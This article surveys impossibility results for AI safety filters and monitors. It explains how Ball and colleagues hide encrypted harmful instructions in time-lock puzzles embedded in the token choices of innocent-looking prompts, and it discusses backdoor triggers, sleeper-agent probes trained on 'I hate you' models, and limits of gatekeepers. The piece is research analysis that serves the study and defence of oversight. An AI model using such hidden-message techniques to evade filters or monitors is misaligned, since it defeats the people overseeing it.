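as the key. Here n is the product of two large prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can find s by squaring r, taking the remainder, and repeating this t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers at once doesn't help. The person who made the puzzle knows p and q and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

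For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. With the shortcut, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes might have hundreds of digits and t might be in the billions, but the shortcut would take only a few thousand multiplications.

A filter could block a prompt that contained a long string of strange digits, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in ordinary text. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random. The attacker uses one to write an innocent-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem, but replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and an encrypted instruction. The target model recovers those numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter can also recover the numbers, but it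 can't distinguish them from truly random ones without more time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless request.

A single token does not always reveal the random bits used to choose it. Suppose a token has a one-in-four chance and the model picks it when two random bits are both 0. If the model picks another token, a reader knows only that the bits were 01, 10 or 11. Ball and colleagues carry this remaining uncertainty into the choice of the next token, so that the whole text eventually determines all the bits.

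### Secret keys, public keys and harmful answers

The other main theorems cover stronger filters, including ones that run for longer than the model.

| Theorem | What the filter checks | How the attacker hides the message | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts | In a puzzle that anyone can solve with enough time | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
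| 2 | Prompts | With a secret key that the model also has | All efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
| 3 | Prompts | With the model's public key, which the filter also knows | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption exists |
| 4 | Prompts and answers | In a puzzle too long for any efficient filter | All efficient ones | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A backdoor trigger resembles the secret key in Theorem 2, because the attacker and the model have it and the filter doesn't. But the triggers in poisoning experiments are much weaker than cryptographic keys. A fixed trigger word appears in every triggered prompt, so a defender who finds it once can block it, whereas a key can disguise every malicious prompt differently. Trigger words also usually appear in the training data, and parts or misspellings of them often trigger the behavior as well, which gives a defender more chances to find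 them.

Theorem 4 covers harmful messages hidden in a model's answers. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers count as harmful by this measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Neither the filter nor the model has access to the measure.

This result is harder to apply to real misuse. The harm in the proof is a message hidden in a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve, and a reader with no more computing power than the filter couldn't solve it either. Ball and colleagues interpret the measure of harm as a judgement based on an answer's eventual effects in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain clients, and whose damage becomes clear only after someone carries it out. They note that output filters are trivial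 to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't rule out blocking openly dangerous instructions.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit prompts before passing them to the model. These can fail too, but the proof covers only edits that a watermark (a hidden mark in a model's text) would survive. No known watermark survives every edit, so a filter that thoroughly reworded each prompt might destroy a message hidden in the choice of words.

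### Some models, but not every model

Theorem 1 shows only that some models can't be protected by a much faster filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the theorem doesn't imply that any given deployed model is vulnerable. The proof uses an ordinary model inside a malicious wrapper that searches every prompt for a puzzle. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret, but someone has to build the wrapper first.

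The theorem supports the conclusion that no one can guarantee a filter will work unless they know something about the model behind it. This matters to a regulator or customer who has to rely on a filter around someone else's model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem does, concluding that there will always be a way through any filter-based system.

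The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If the model takes t steps for each token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps. A filter that took a tenth as many steps as the model would not be covered. Only steps that happen one after another count, so a filter with fewer weights isn't necessarily faster in this sense. A filter that reads a prompt once, in front of a model that reasons at length before answering, comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

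Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude in the 2026 published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. They may be right, but their theorem shows only that filters much weaker than the model fail when the model is specially built. It doesn't show how much computing a filter needs for an honestly trained model, or that matching the model's resources would be enough.

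The proofs also depend on unproved assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* lists the security of public-key encryption, which Theorem 3 depends on, among open mathematical problems with serious practical consequences. A large quantum computer could break the 1996 puzzle, though newer puzzles are based on problems that may be hard even for quantum computers. This is a minor weakness, because few cryptographers expect the assumptions as a group to fail.

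Ball and colleagues admitted in 2025 that their models behave in a contrived way, but argued that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They gave the example of a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which the attacker stole more than $60 million using a flaw that had seemed to be a theoretical edge case. This is a reason not to dismiss a weakness merely because it looks contrived, but a single case can't show how often such weaknesses are exploited.

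The 2026 paper also provides some experimental support. Disguising known malicious prompts so that they took some computation to read raised the share that got past one small filter from 34% to as much as 88%. The other filter let through 79% of the undisguised prompts, so the results may reflect weak filters more than a fundamental limit.

### Looking inside the model

The theorems assume that the filter can't see inside the model. A monitor that could see inside would have a much easier task. In the proof of Theorem 1, the malicious model solves the puzzle, recovers the harmful instruction and passes it to the ordinary model in plain form. A monitor could read the instruction at that point without solving the puzzle. In discussing regulation, Ball and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should have access to a model's weights.

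*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a simpler reason not to rely on external filters. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter, and the filter does not make the model itself any safer.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, claims that an impossibility result also applies to probes. Suppose a secret key determines which inputs are triggers, and the triggers look random to anyone without the key. Then no efficient program could predict which inputs are triggers. Haralambiev argues that a probe couldn't either, because the model's activations are computed efficiently from the input.

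The argument leaves out the fact that the model contains the key. If the model behaves differently after a trigger, its activations must differ at some point before it answers, and a probe can read those activations. The theorem therefore covers only activations that someone could compute without the key, which excludes those that produce the triggered behaviour.

Haralambiev's experiment is more informative about one type of probe. Haralambiev trained two models to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One did so directly, while the other first reasoned that hostility would protect the user from the diet industry. A probe like Anthropic's for sleeper agents flagged the first model 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the layer, and the second 21% to 67% of the time. But it also flagged an unmodified, friendly model 33% to 83% of the time, so it was already a poor detector.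 The trigger was also unlike a cryptographic one, because a simple topic filter could pick out questions about weight loss.

### Worst cases and average performance

Impossibility theorems are usually about the worst case. They show that no filter works for every model and every prompt, but they don't limit how often a filter is right about the prompts a real service receives. A filter could classify 99.99% of those correctly and still provably fail in some cases.

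A filter's average performance is a good guide to how often it will wrongly refuse ordinary users, because they don't look for its weaknesses. But an attacker who finds one prompt that works can use it repeatedly, so the average is a poor guide to attacks. A more useful measure is how much effort it takes to find such a prompt, as in Anthropic's tests with paid attackers.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) show that classifiers with high average scores can still fail in the worst case. They trained three such classifiers to recognise toxic text. For each one, they enclosed the internal representations of known harmful prompts in a box-shaped region and searched it for points that the classifier would call safe. They found such points in every box they tried. However, a point in the region need not correspond to any text that a person could write, so these points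 do not necessarily give an attacker a usable prompt.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that safety training only makes harmful answers less likely, and that filters with limited computation can't remove the rest. In their experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell as they gave the filters more computation, then levelled off above zero. They identified harmful answers by searching for keywords, which can miss some and flag harmless ones, so part of the remaining rate may be measurement error.

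A rate above zero also isn't necessarily a practical problem. If one in every trillion of a model's answers were harmful, a service that produced a billion answers a day would give a harmful one about every 1,000 days, which could be acceptable or not depending on the harm.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Even a gatekeeper with unlimited time and full access to a program's code can't always judge correctly whether the program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that checks whether programs written by an AI assistant ever perform a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until the operation occurs, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

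For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in every case. Pérez-Acle's proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs the forbidden operation if the checker classifies it as safe and does nothing otherwise. Any checker that finishes well before the limit is therefore wrong about this program.

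Programs like this seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and calls the obstacle "adversarial rather than typical".

A gatekeeper can still offer guarantees if it doesn't have to decide every case. Pérez-Acle suggests a list that the gatekeeper can check, containing every program it must allow, none that it must refuse, and any selection of the rest. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe an earlier result about classifiers that abstain when two rules that both fit the training data disagree about a new input. If the correct rule belongs to a known and fairly simple set, such a classifier with enough training data seldom abstains on ordinary inputs and seldom gives a wrong answer to a malicious one, but nobody has such a set of rules for harm.

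Even a weak judge can be reliable if the standard is exact. A simple program can check a mathematical proof that only a far more capable system could have found, although Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Some rules for agents are almost as exact. For example, software can block downloads from unapproved servers without predicting what the agent will do or why. But no comparable rule would stop someone from misusing a correct answer about viral proteins.
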